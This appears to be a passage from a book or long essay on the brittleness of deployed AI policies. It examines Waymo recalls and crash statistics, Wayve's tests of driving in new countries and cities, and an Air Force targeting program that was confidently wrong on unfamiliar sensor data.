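Sometimes a policy starts to fail even though the streets have not changed. American drivers must stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its robotaxis out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting robotaxi as an obstruction to the bus, and the robotaxi drove on while the arm was out.

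NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that the keep-clear feature predates the problem. The feature had worked with the old predictions, so the update that changed them in effect changed the feature's environment. Its reliance on the old predictions is an example of the buried assumptions that Horswill described.

Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry a year later because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the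 remedy. Either the update did not fully correct the fault, or cars were also passing buses for some other reason.

Another recall followed a collision in which a robotaxi had been obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Only the car's information about the officer had changed, so this was a changed observation. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November 2026, before it filed the recall.

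The cases are good evidence that a deployed driving policy can be brittle. They are weaker evidence that learning caused the brittleness, because the recall reports do not show which parts of the software Waymo trained and which its engineers wrote by hand.

### What crash rates leave out

Overall, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers have, over about 249 million miles. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) gives the company's figure for all injury crashes as 82% fewer, over 220 million miles up to March 2026. Both figures are Waymo's own calculations and depend on how it matched human drivers to the places where its cars run. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) independently analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though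 the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

Incident reports leave out the departures from training that a policy handles successfully. Ordinary streets are full of small surprises, so a policy that failed at every such departure would have a much worse record after hundreds of millions of miles.

Like an overall test score, though, a crash rate can conceal brittleness. Suppose a robotaxi has 95% fewer serious crashes than a human driver in ordinary conditions, but 50 times as many in conditions that make up one mile in 10,000. If the human rate is 1 in both, the robotaxi's overall rate is

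$$0.9999 \times 0.05 + 0.0001 \times 50 \approx 0.055 ,$$

and its owner can still report 94.5% fewer serious crashes.

Crash rates also exclude most of the failures described above. The cars that entered closed lanes or passed school buses did not hit anyone, and a stalled car that delays an ambulance is not counted as a crash. Stopping when in doubt may even lower the crash rate while shifting the harm to other people.

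Incident counts have the opposite weakness, because they lack a denominator. Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November happened while the fleet completed nearly three million paid rides. Only some of those rides used freeways, which Waymo served in just five of its markets, so the rate per freeway trip was higher than the rate per ride by an unknown factor. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle easily. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. Both could be true, because people have little reason to post videos of uneventful rides.

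### People behind the cars

In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars. These workers may help during a smooth ride without the passenger noticing, so Waymo's record reflects both the policy and its support staff. The power cut showed how much the cars relied on that support, but outsiders cannot measure this reliance on ordinary days.

Companies also choose much of what they release. At a state hearing in January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the city's hearing in March, the company declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars each remote operator was responsible for, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. City officials wanted those figures for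 emergency planning, and a researcher would need them to estimate the harm from each stoppage.

Even with full disclosure, the causes of a rise in incidents would be hard to separate. The December 2025 recall affected 3,067 vehicles, and the November 2026 recall affected 4,488. Between the two, Waymo repeatedly updated its software, added cities and expanded what its cars were allowed to do. A rise in incidents over such a period may mean that the policy got worse, or only that the company sent more cars into harder places.

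### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues chose driving as their test of robustness. In January 2025 they called it "exceedingly ambitious" to train a policy only in the United States and use it in Britain without further training. Human drivers manage the same switch with some discomfort.

The British company Wayve soon reported a test in the other direction, in which a model that had never driven on the right-hand side of the road drove in the United States. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports the company's finding that performance lagged at first, improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and showed a 40-fold improvement after another 400 hours. Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks, and training on them brought the model close to its British performance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

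Wayve presented this as a success, and it does show fast adaptation, but it also implies a steep initial loss. If the 40-fold improvement is measured from before the model trained on the new roads, and the model ended near its British level, it must have started about 40 times worse than it was in Britain. Nearly all of that gap would be regret, because the same model later closed it on the same kind of roads. The report does not explain what the multiples measure, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the result agrees with what Lehman and colleagues expected.

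Three months later, Wayve drove a single model in 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia without retraining it between cities. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (Wayve, 2025) reports more than 10,000 hours of driving, half of it in dense urban areas. Wayve had no data from about 13 of the cities. This is stronger evidence of general skill than the first test, but it doesn't repeat that test, because the training data by then included driving in London, the San Francisco area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. The model had therefore already been trained to drive on both sides of the road. A new city presented an unfamiliar combination of mostly familiar things, such as hairpin bends in the Alps.

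People also supervised every drive, and Wayve did not publish how often they had to take over. The model could have completed the tour even if it needed help every ten minutes.

A robotaxi may carry a human driver because the law requires one, even if the software doesn't need one. When Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London in September 2026, a driver sat ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars have private hire licences, which legally require a driver, according to Popa (*Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). The service also doesn't test whether the software transfers to a new city, because some of Wayve's training data came from London.

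Waymo is taking its software from America to Britain, the move Lehman and colleagues had in mind, but with preparation. Local drivers first covered tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and Waymo used that mileage to train the software in a simulated London. The software then began driving the cars in London, with specialists behind the wheel. It had already driven 170 million miles without a driver in the United States. Waymo had hoped to open a full service by September 2026 but still lacked permits in November, so the delay is evidence about regulation more than about the software. Auto Express put the likely launch in 2027.

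Companies can therefore move a driving policy to another country with a modest amount of local data. It is still unknown whether a policy trained in only one country could now work in another without any local data, because companies that want to sell rides have little reason to try it.

### A targeting program that was confidently wrong

The US Air Force had a similar problem with a predictor when it tested an experimental target-recognition program. The program was not in operational use, so the case is a field test rather than a record of deployment. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports the account that Major General Daniel Simpson gave at a public event.

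The program had worked well when its sensor viewed one missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent". The 90% in the headline was the program's own confidence, not an accuracy measured earlier. An analyst who relied on that confidence would have expected about 10 errors in 100 identifications and got about 75.

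Simpson worried more about the misplaced confidence than about the errors. That makes sense for a predictor because, as with MYCIN's cholera prescription, nothing in the output would have prompted the user to check it.

The test is a rough measurement of brittleness. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so nobody can tell which change lowered performance. Simpson gave no exact score for the original conditions, and the account mentions no second program trained on the overhead images. Without that comparison, we can't separate regret from the difficulty of the new task.

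Simpson blamed the training data, and Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, traced this kind of brittleness to data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. According to the article, developers of driverless cars can collect more examples, whereas the armed forces may have many images of one type and hardly any of another. Pictures of pedestrians are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles. Researchers increasingly generate artificial images from real ones to fill the gap, but they still have to think of including views from above.
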